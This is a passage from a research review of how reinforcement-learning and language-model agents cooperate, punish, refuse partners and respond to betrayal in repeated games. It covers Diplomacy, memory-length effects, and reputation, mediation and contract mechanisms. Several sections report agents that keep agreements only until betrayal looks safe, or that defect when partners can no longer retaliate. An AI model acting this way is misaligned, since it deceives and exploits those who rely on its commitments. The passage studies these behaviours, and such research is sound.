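*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) studied two agents that could refuse to play with each other. Each learned one policy for cooperating and another for keeping the tie. They played a donation game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$ only if both chose to, and otherwise both got 0. To separate cause from effect, the researchers fixed one policy of one agent and let the rest develop over 200,000 episodes of ten rounds.

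| Fixed behaviour of one agent | No chance to cut the tie | A chance every second round | A chance every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both learn everything | Defection | Defection | Defection |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation falls, then recovers |
| Plays tit-for-tat | Mostly cooperation | Mostly cooperation, but slower | Mostly cooperation, and soonest |
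| Keeps the tie only if the partner last cooperated | Defection | Defection | Defection |

The second row shows how refusal can protect a cooperator. Without refusal, the other agent learns to take 2 every round while the cooperator loses 1. Once the cooperator learns to cut the tie after a defection, both get 0 when it does, so the other agent can earn more by cooperating.

But when two agents aren't playing each other, both get 0 whatever they would have done, so neither learns anything about cooperating. This is the hot stove effect again, except that the refused partner also loses its chance to learn. It probably explains why tit-for-tat pairs took longer to cooperate when they could cut the tie every second round than when they couldn't cut it.

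Ueshima and colleagues tested this by having each agent keep or cut the tie at random instead of learning when to cut it. The agents then played in only a quarter of rounds and developed almost no cooperation, even when one of them played tit-for-tat. Part of that drop in cooperation is automatic, since agents can't cooperate in rounds they don't play. Still, they did worse than agents that couldn't cut the tie.

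Refusing defectors was also not enough to start cooperation, as the last row shows. The agent with the fixed refusal rule could still defect, and it did. Both agents soon defected all the time, so neither learned that cooperating would have kept the tie. The zero payoff for being alone may contribute to this, because two defectors also earn 0 from each other and so gain nothing by leaving.

Even the successful refusers made many mistakes. When agents that always cooperated could cut the tie every round, they chose to keep it 63% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 40% of the time after it had defected. When they could cut it only every second round, the figures were 33% and 29%. The agents in this second case had learned to distrust their partner almost regardless of what it did, and with only two agents, they had nobody else to play with.

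### Punishing a partner

Agents can also stay with a partner and make defection less rewarding. In Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, five agents played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds per episode and could give up some of their own reward to reduce another agent's by 3. Direct punishment let agents punish their own partner, while third-party punishment let agents outside the game punish the players. In some runs agents also chose their partners by reputation, and in others they had random partners.

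The agents learned to punish defectors and to cooperate only when they received a bonus for punishing. Without the bonus, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 overall but gained reputation, which could attract better partners. No population in this version learned to punish or to cooperate, even when agents could choose their partners. In the other version, the bonus turned the loss into a gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate.

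With the bonus, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, but populations that used direct punishment earned more in total. These populations often punished cooperators at first, then learned to punish only defectors. Agents under third-party punishment never completely stopped punishing cooperators, which lowered rewards for both sides.

Adding partner choice to direct punishment raised cooperation slightly and made it fluctuate less later on. Adding it to third-party punishment slowed learning a little. All six combinations that Dasgupta and Musolesi compared included punishment, so the results don't directly show whether choosing another partner works better than punishing. The closest test is the version without the bonus, where agents could choose partners and rarely punished on purpose. Cooperation failed in that version, unlike in the experiment by Anastassacos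 and colleagues. But the agents still made at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random, and the resulting punishments may have made cooperation harder to learn.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

The most direct comparison between refusing to work with a betrayer and punishing one comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Players gain by coordinating because one player's armies can support another's attack. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

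In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned the game without communication, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. Without training them further, the researchers added two procedures for making agreements about the next turn. One let two players agree not to attack each other, and the other let them agree on exactly what each would do. The agents looked for good deals by simulating how the next turn might go with and without each deal. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

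The researchers then introduced agents that broke agreements. The more capable kind, the Conditional Deviator, assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move on that assumption. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. A single deviator that won three times as often as each of six honest opponents would win a third of all games.

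They tested two defences, both of which apply for the rest of the game once a partner has broken an agreement:

- A Binary Negotiator refuses to negotiate with that partner. It makes no more offers to it and rejects all of its offers.
- A Sanctioning Agent tries to make that partner lose. Instead of maximising its own estimated chance of winning, $V_i$, it maximises $V_i - \alpha V_j$, where $V_j$ is the betrayer's chance. Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the agent cares as much about harming the betrayer as about winning.

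Refusal greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but the deviators could still win more often than the refusers when few players refused. Sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

Refusal is weaker here partly because it doesn't end the interaction. The betrayer stays on the board, can still attack the agent that refuses it, and can keep making agreements with players it hasn't betrayed. Refusal takes away only the benefit of future agreements with its victims, whereas sanctions can leave the betrayer worse off than if it had never negotiated. Sanctioning may also set an agent back unusually little in Diplomacy, because the other players gain any chance of winning that the betrayer loses. In a market, an agent might gain nothing by ruining a dishonest supplier.

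### How betrayers adapted

A Conditional Deviator breaks an agreement whenever it sees even a small gain, so it provokes its opponents early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that estimates its immediate gain from breaking an agreement and how strongly the others could still retaliate. It keeps every agreement until the gain is above one threshold and their ability to retaliate is below another, and from then on it acts like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents.

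| | Agreements not to attack | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best Learned Deviator's lead over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games it won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The best Learned Deviator was honest nearly all the time and gained only 1.7% more wins, which means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3% if every game has one winner. The threat of sanctions made almost all agreements reliable without changing the deviator's objective.

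An agent that keeps 99.8% of its agreements would have an excellent reputation score, yet it breaks its word when its partners are least able to respond. A partner could predict this only by looking at the agent's current incentives as well as its record. The partner could make the same two estimates and refuse agreements once betrayal looked attractive, but both defences in the experiment react only after a betrayal. Refusing in advance might also lead betrayers to act earlier, before their partners stopped negotiating.

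Kramár and colleagues tuned the Learned Deviator only against Sanctioning Agents, so the comparison between the two defences is incomplete. A deviator tuned against Binary Negotiators might break more agreements, since it would face a weaker penalty.

It is also unclear whether agents would keep imposing sanctions if they could learn to stop. The researchers wrote both defences by hand and used reinforcement learning only to teach the agents to play the game. Punishing a betrayer reduces an agent's own chance of winning, while the other players benefit without giving anything up. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so its members have some incentive to stop punishing or to start breaking agreements themselves. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or reputations that carry over between games,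 might make honesty more stable.

These agents can't mistake an honest partner for a betrayer, because each agreement lists the permitted moves, everyone sees the moves, and honest agents never break an agreement by accident. So refusing to negotiate with a betrayer for the rest of the game never stops two honest players from cooperating. If 1% of honest agreements looked broken, about 63% of honest pairs of Binary Negotiators would have stopped negotiating after 100 agreements. Honest Sanctioning Agents in the same position would be trying to make each other lose.

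## Controlled games between two or three language-model agents

A reinforcement learning agent has to learn how to treat a partner from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness, grudges and revenge. It plays a game by reading a description of the rules and past moves, then writing its next move. Researchers can therefore test it without further training and control exactly what it sees. The results hold for the particular models and prompts tested. In most of these games, players can't refuse a partner, so an agent that expects betrayal must either defect or risk being exploited.

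### Early results: grudges and leniency

The first studies seemed to give conflicting results on how language models respond to betrayal. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 cooperated in a short repeated prisoner's dilemma but was unforgiving once its partner defected. In *Nicer than humans* (2025), Fontana and colleagues had older models play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 seldom defected first and tended to be lenient.

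Both results could be right, because the studies used different models, opponents and game lengths. A random opponent often cooperates again soon after a defection, which gives a model some reason to forgive. Refusing to forgive can also lose an agent more in a longer game. In the running example, an agent that stops cooperating for good after round 3 loses at most 14 units in a ten-round game but up to 194 in a 100-round game.

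The wording of a prompt can also affect cooperation. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Proverbio and colleagues in which models cooperated more when prompted in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. A finding that GPT-4 is unforgiving therefore applies to the model with a particular prompt and opponent, and may not carry over to other settings.

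### Longer memory and less cooperation

Early studies rarely ran for more than ten rounds, too few to show what a long shared history does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds. Each copy could see all players' moves in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round, asked them to maximise their long-run total, and had them write out their reasoning before each move. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in four games:

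- In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 200 each for mutual cooperation and 100 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 300 and its victim got 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each kept a point or paid it into a fund, which grew by half before all three shared it equally. They got 1.5 each if everyone paid and 1 each if nobody did.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. If they made the same claim, they both got that amount. Otherwise both got the lower claim, and the player who had claimed more gave 2 points to the other. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
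- In the trust game, two players moved at the same time and got 10 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. The payoffs when only one defected depended on the player's role.

In theory, cooperation should have been easy to sustain in this prisoner's dilemma. A betrayal gains 100 once but can lose 100 in every later round, so grim trigger, which answers one betrayal with permanent defection, deters it whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.5. The table shows the share of cooperative moves for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

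| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds visible | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75.4% | 50.4% | 13.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 47.0% | 45.7% | 6.9% |
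| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 81.7% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 85.3% |

Most models cooperated little when they saw no history, since they could neither reward nor punish a partner. Cooperation usually rose sharply once they could see one or two rounds. Longer histories then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations, by 3 to 85 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds.

Liu and colleagues call the other ten combinations immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or above, except in one where it fell to 90% with ten visible rounds. Whether a model was immune could depend on the game. Five of the seven models were immune in the prisoner's dilemma, but only one was in the trust game.

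Even a short history could reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 85% of its moves in the prisoner's dilemma when it was shown three past rounds and in only 36% when it was shown five. Increasing the history from five rounds to 80 changed its cooperation rate less than increasing it from three to five.

A longer record of past moves could make it harder to recover from a defection. If an agent judges its partner by the share of cooperative moves it can see, one cooperative move after a long run of defections raises that share from 0 to 50% when the agent sees two rounds, but only to 1.25% when it sees 80. Tit-for-tat avoids this problem because it depends only on the partner's last move.

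Gemma-3-12B's written reasoning in the trust game fits this account. With two rounds visible, it decided to cooperate after a defection to break the pattern. With 80 visible, it wrote that its partner always defected and chose to keep defecting for a steady 4 points.

Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about reciprocity. First, several models cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so they never faced a defection and their perfect scores don't show whether they would forgive one. Second, the researchers ran each combination only three times, and the results sometimes varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 67% cooperation in the traveller's dilemma with 20 visible rounds, with a standard deviation of 43 points, so it must have cooperated nearly always in some runs and hardly ever in others. Third, the cooperation rate exaggerates some of the losses. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B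 in the traveller's dilemma, cooperation fell from 89% to 8%, but the average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The agents had apparently settled on claiming 4 instead of 5, which counts as defection but reduces payoffs only slightly.

### Testing what causes the decline

A longer history lengthens the prompt and adds more past defections to it. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table compares these agents with agents that saw 80 real rounds or only two.

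| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented cooperative rounds, then 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

The length of the record alone therefore can't explain the decline. All five models cooperated more with a long, good record than with a short, real one, so a long memory can also support cooperation. But most of the record had to be good. When half of it was real, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 11–12% of the time.

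This test removes defections and adds cooperation at the same time, so it doesn't show which change matters. A second version, in the traveller's dilemma, partly separates the two. When the invented rounds included mutual defections as well as mutual cooperation, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 42% to 3% and Mistral-7B's from 52% to 29%, while Gemma-3-12B's barely changed. The effect of visible defections therefore varies widely between models.

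Editing an agent's memory would be a risky way to make it forgiving. Both players in these tests were copies of one model with similarly edited records. An agent that wrongly remembered 78 good rounds would probably be easy for a real cheat to exploit.

The researchers also paired agents that saw two past rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, mixed pairs cooperated less than short-memory pairs and more than long-memory pairs for all five models tested. Within each mixed pair, the long-memory agent cooperated 10 to 28 points less than its partner. That gap may not come from memory alone, because the short-memory agent was always player 1 and the payoffs differed by role.

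In the public goods game, one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B paid into the fund 37.7% of the time, while its two long-memory partners paid 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe the lone cooperator as resilient, but it kept forgiving partners who exploited it. These rates imply that it averaged about 0.86 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have kept by never paying, while its partners averaged about 1.19. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B, by contrast, cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups in which every copy had a short memory (83%) or a long one (46%).

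In another test, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they dwelt on future rounds and mutual benefit, regardless of which move followed. With 80 visible rounds, the retrained model cooperated at least 95% of the time in all four games, up from 17–85%. Three of the games weren't in the training data. In one of those, the traveller's dilemma, the cooperative move had a different label than in training, so the model can't simply have memorised a label.

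The retrained model may still have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead, because 98% of the selected reasoning ended in cooperation. Training another copy on cooperative reasoning that never mentions the future would help separate the two explanations. It is also unknown whether the retrained model would still punish a partner that cheats, because it played only against copies of itself, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally would get the same near-perfect scores.

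### Is it distrust?

To check whether long memories make models suspicious, Liu and colleagues counted words from two lists in the agents' written reasoning, one of defensive words such as "betray", "risk" and "exploit", and one of cooperative words such as "trust", "mutual" and "together".

| Model | Defensive words per 1,000, with 2 and 80 visible rounds | Cooperative words per 1,000, with 2 and 80 visible rounds |
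|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.2, 10.7 | 42.0, 37.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 11.5, 12.3 | 30.4, 28.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.5, 16.9 | 23.8, 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9, 9.4 | 16.8, 10.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4, 12.9 | 35.6, 15.3 |

The main change was that agents wrote less about cooperating. Their defensive language hardly changed, and it fell slightly for four of the five models. The agents seem less to have become afraid of betrayal than to have stopped considering cooperation, so "distrust" is an interpretation of their behavior. The word counts are also imprecise, because the cooperative list includes "optimal", which an agent could just as well use about defecting, and "trust", which counts as cooperative even in "I can't trust this player".

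After 80 rounds of mutual defection, an agent that expects another defection is probably right. Its partner is a copy that expects the same, so both forecasts stay correct because neither agent tests them. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium, except that these agents see each other's moves. They never see how the other would respond if they started cooperating again and kept it up.

### Does reasoning reduce cooperation?

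Earlier studies by Li and Shirado and by Piedrahita and colleagues found that models built to reason at length can cooperate less than ordinary ones, although written reasoning might be expected to help a model see the value of a long relationship. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning within each model by repeating their games with an instruction to give only the move.

With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. Some differences were large. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its move and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Many were small compared with the variation between runs.

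Reasoning sometimes increased cooperation. Gemma-3-12B paid into the public fund more than half the time when it reasoned. When it gave only its move, it almost never paid, except when it saw exactly three past rounds. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 91% when it saw two past rounds to 2% when it saw 80.

Cooperating without reasoning may also have little to do with trust. When Llama-3.3-70B played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, it cooperated every time, even when it saw no history. It seems to have cooperated by default, like a program that cooperates with everyone. That works well with copies of itself but would let a cheating partner exploit it.

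### Generous and extortionate partners

To test whether a model is reciprocating or just cooperating by default, researchers can pair it with partners whose behaviour they control. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did this with five small open-weight models, three trained to reason at length and two ordinary chat models. The models played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it scored 5 and its partner scored 0.

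Each model played against generous and extortionate programs that chose their moves with fixed probabilities. The most generous program began by cooperating and kept cooperating as long as the model did. If the model defected, the program sometimes still cooperated. The harshest extortionist began by defecting. It then cooperated 69% of the time following mutual cooperation, 54% of the time when it had just defected and the model had cooperated, and never when the model had just defected.

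Jung and colleagues used two measures. Discrimination is a model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. Response to betrayal is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after its partner exploits it. On both measures, 0 means the model makes no distinction and 1 is the highest possible score.

| Model | Kind | Discrimination | Response to betrayal |
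|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Chat | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen3-8B nearly always stopped cooperating after a betrayal, while Llama-3.1-8B became more cooperative. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models retaliate and chat models comply passively. But Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, hardly distinguished between partners, and five models, three of one type and two of the other, are a weak basis for a general rule.

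A high discrimination score isn't necessarily in a model's interest either. The probabilities above imply that a model that always cooperates with the harshest extortionist earns about 1.9 a round in a long game, while the extortionist earns about 3.7. A model that always defects earns 1, so it gives up about 0.9 a round to punish a program that can't learn from the punishment. Retaliating might be worthwhile if it deterred other extortionists, but the experiment doesn't reward deterrence. If the model could refuse to play and earn more than 1.9 on its own, refusing would be better than always cooperating or always defecting.

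The reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote shows how it sometimes talked itself out of cooperating. It let $p$ be the chance that its partner would cooperate and compared the expected payoffs for a single round:

$$\text{defect: } 5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1, \qquad \text{cooperate: } 3p.$$

In a single round, defecting is better for every value of $p$. Over repeated rounds, it is a mistake to treat $p$ as fixed, because the partner's next move depends on what the model does now. With the generous partner described above, a model that always cooperates gets 3 a round, while one that always defects gets about 2.2.

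The researchers then added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. This raised Qwen3-8B's discrimination score from 0.53 to 0.80, mostly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The only other model they tried it on was Llama-3.1-8B, where it made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B's failure to cooperate therefore seems to come partly from how it framed the problem. The researchers had also told the models that the game would last exactly 30 rounds, which gives a selfish player a reason to defect at the end and can make earlier cooperation harder to justify.

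In another test, models played single games with strangers who had a public image score. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and chat models 37 points more often. When their own move was private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with the highest possible score than against those one point lower, perhaps because a very trusting partner is easier to exploit. The score treats every defection alike, so the test can't show whether models would excuse an agent for defecting against a cheat.

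Each group in the last test had five agents, all copies of one model, that played each other in anonymous pairs. The researchers told two agents in some groups to be patient and forgiving. This raised the other agents' cooperation rate by 14 points in groups of Qwen3-8B and 12 points in groups of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but lowered it by 12 points in groups of Llama-3.1-8B and 9 points in groups of Gemma-3-12B.

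### Talking before each move

Players in the experiments above saw only moves, but deployed agents usually exchange messages too. Leon and colleagues studied a game in which two agents talked briefly, then each chose to split or steal a prize, with the same payoffs as in *SODE*. One agent ran on one of four small open-weight models and played one of 20 characters, such as a forgiving student or a car salesman who thinks only of profit. The other was always GPT-4.1 mini. The agents played 160 sessions of 15 rounds each, in Portuguese.

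Both agents chose to split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The model often mattered more than the character it played. Phi4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they played, while the two Gemma models varied more. The trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently. The analytical characters exploited their partner most often, but there were only two of them.

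Messages about revenge were most common when both agents stole, whereas an agent that exploited a cooperative partner was more likely to talk about money or practical needs. This suggests that mutual defection often came from retaliation, while one-sided betrayal was more calculated. But another language model classified the messages, and the agents were told to explain their decisions in terms of their characters' lives, so their messages may reflect the story they were given as much as the reason for their move.

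The study gives little evidence about how models respond to a particular kind of partner, because GPT-4.1 mini had no fixed strategy. Agents running on Ministral also often announced their move at the end of their message, before their partner had chosen. Some of the strategy labels aren't justified by the moves. For example, an agent that split until its partner stole in round 14, and then stole in round 15, counts as a grim trigger player, although a tit-for-tat player would have made the same moves.

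### Larger and newer models

These memory and partner tests did not include the strongest commercial systems of early 2026. Two studies from that year include such systems and find large differences between them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests 25 models from seven companies in 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and kept cooperating after a betrayal. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, cooperated 1.5% of the time because it reasoned that defection was always the better move.

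Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and then defected in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. This resembles the deviators in Diplomacy that kept their agreements until a betrayal looked safe. If Gemini 3 Pro had played this way against every partner, its cooperation rate would have been 90%. The actual rate was 56.8%, so it must have defected much more in other games or against other opponents.

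*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini in an evolutionary simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a tendency to cooperate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This tendency is compatible with the large differences between models in the other study, since both depend on the opponents and the prompt.

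Neither study varied how much history the models could see, so it is unclear whether long memories would reduce cooperation among these systems. The open-weight results don't settle that question. GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from one round up, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games.

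## Language-model populations with reputation, contracts or a choice of partner

Two models that play each other repeatedly can respond to how the other has behaved. In a larger population, a model often deals with partners it has never met, so designers may have to make cooperation worthwhile with additions such as public records, enforceable payments or the freedom to leave. Researchers have compared several of these additions in controlled games, but they have studied refusing partners much less.

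### Comparing mechanisms in the same games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play the four games that Liu and colleagues used in their study of memory: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and had every model play every other, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. They then added one of these mechanisms at a time:

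- Under repetition, the same players meet for many rounds, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They see the last three rounds.
- Under simple reputation, players get new random partners every round and see what each partner did in its last three rounds.
- Under extended reputation, they also see what the partner's earlier partners had done before that, and so on back through the same three rounds.
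- Under mediation, players may hand their move to a mediator, a program that moves for everyone who delegates to it. Its move depends on how many players delegate, and everyone knows its rule in advance.
- Under contracts, players may sign an agreement that attaches a payment to each move. It takes effect only if everyone signs, and the game then transfers the points automatically.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of, and the game used the proposal with the most votes. None of the mechanisms allowed a model to refuse to play.

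### Why the mechanisms can work

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

A mediator can make cooperation safe by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for the one that delegates if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing its own move. If B doesn't delegate, A still loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects on its behalf. With a mediator, ordinary agents can each cooperate only if the other is bound to do the same, as programs can when they read each other's code.

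A contract can go further and make trust unnecessary. Suppose that anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, these transfers cancel out and each player still ends up with 2. If A cooperates and B defects, A gets 0 from the game and 2 from B. Cooperating therefore gives A 2 points whatever B does, while defecting gives it only 1, so A should cooperate even if it has no idea what B will do.

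Repetition and reputation rely on threats instead, and a threat deters cheating only if players would carry it out. Nash equilibrium doesn't require players to be willing to punish, because nobody cheats in a cooperative equilibrium, so nobody has to punish. Game theorists often use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must remain its best choice after any sequence of moves, including a betrayal. Grim trigger meets this requirement because once A expects B to defect forever, A can do no better than defect too.

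Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all support cooperation in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their proof for extended reputation uses Sugden's standing rule, which lets an agent defect on a partner in bad standing without losing its own good standing. The rule requires an agent to know whether its partner's past defections were justified. Under simple reputation, an agent might see that A defected on D but not that D had cheated someone earlier. A could then lose its good standing for punishing D, so it might do better to cooperate with D. For simple reputation, the researchers prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium.

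The proof for extended reputation also assumes that players see the whole history. With a limited history, like the three rounds in the experiment, the researchers prove only a Nash equilibrium for repetition and both forms of reputation. Three rounds of punishment are still enough to deter a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma. A betrayal gains 1 point and costs 1 in each of the next three rounds, an expected loss of

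$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 \approx 1.95.$$

None of the mechanisms guarantees cooperation, because constant defection by everybody remains an equilibrium under all of them.

### How the models did

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection for higher payoffs.

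| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
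| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models defected nearly all the time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

Contracts had the highest average, mainly because they worked much better than anything else in the public goods game. Every model could vote for the same well-designed proposal, so they didn't all have to be good at writing contracts. Mediation did slightly worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

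A high average doesn't mean that every model benefited. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14. Full cooperation produces the most total points possible in these games, so whatever the model gained beyond that level must have come at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice to models that occasionally defected.

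### Why reputation did worst

With a reputation mechanism, models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Harsh treatment of defectors can deter cheating, but only if agents treat cooperators better. But the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

That comparison may exaggerate the problem. Players lack a history only in the first round, so the models may have become less cooperative over time for other reasons, such as having met a defector. But their written reasoning suggests that they made little use of good records. They mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions under reputation, and they didn't give reciprocity as a reason for their moves.

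Many agents also had bad records from the start, because the models other than Gemini defected 50–100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. An agent that punished one of these defectors then had a defection on its own record, which gave its next partner a reason to defect, as under image scoring. The models did worse with extended histories, even though these could show that a defection was justified. Tewolde suggests that the extra information may have become clutter, and that the models had no way to agree on a norm for judging it.

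In the prisoner's dilemma with simple reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a good reputation should be worth more to an agent that expects to play longer. With extended reputation, the average payoff was 1.54 when models saw two past rounds and 1.36 when they saw three.

The models did much better with reputation in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator. Both forms of reputation raised the average payoff from 3.67 to about 4.9 out of 5, more than any other mechanism did. The models could apparently use a partner's record to judge whether it was likely to cooperate, but they had difficulty in games where they could also gain by cheating.

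Letting models refuse partners might have limited the damage if the record had listed refusals separately from defections, because refusing a distrusted partner would then not have counted against a model. A version with an agreed rule for good and bad behaviour might also have done better. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these implementations, not to reputation in general.

### Selection for higher payoffs

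Users may abandon models that earn little for them. To see how this would change the population, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let those that earned more than average become more common over 1,000 steps. They calculated this from the payoffs already recorded, so the models neither learned nor played new games.

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that could keep cooperating with each other. In the repeated traveller's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned the full 5 points a round against the final population, while GPT-4o would have earned 2.9. As the less cooperative models became rarer, the others met each other more often and earned even more.

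The method calculates payoffs in any mixture of models from what each model earns against every other model. Under repetition, what happens between two models depends only on those two, but under reputation it also depends on how everyone else has treated them, so a pair has no fixed payoff. The researchers would have had to run the whole population again for every new mixture. Selection might improve results under reputation as much as it did under repetition, but nobody has tested this.

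Selection here also acted only on the original six models, so no new kind of cheat could appear. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that cooperation would resist new cheats like those that repeatedly made it collapse in evolutionary simulations.

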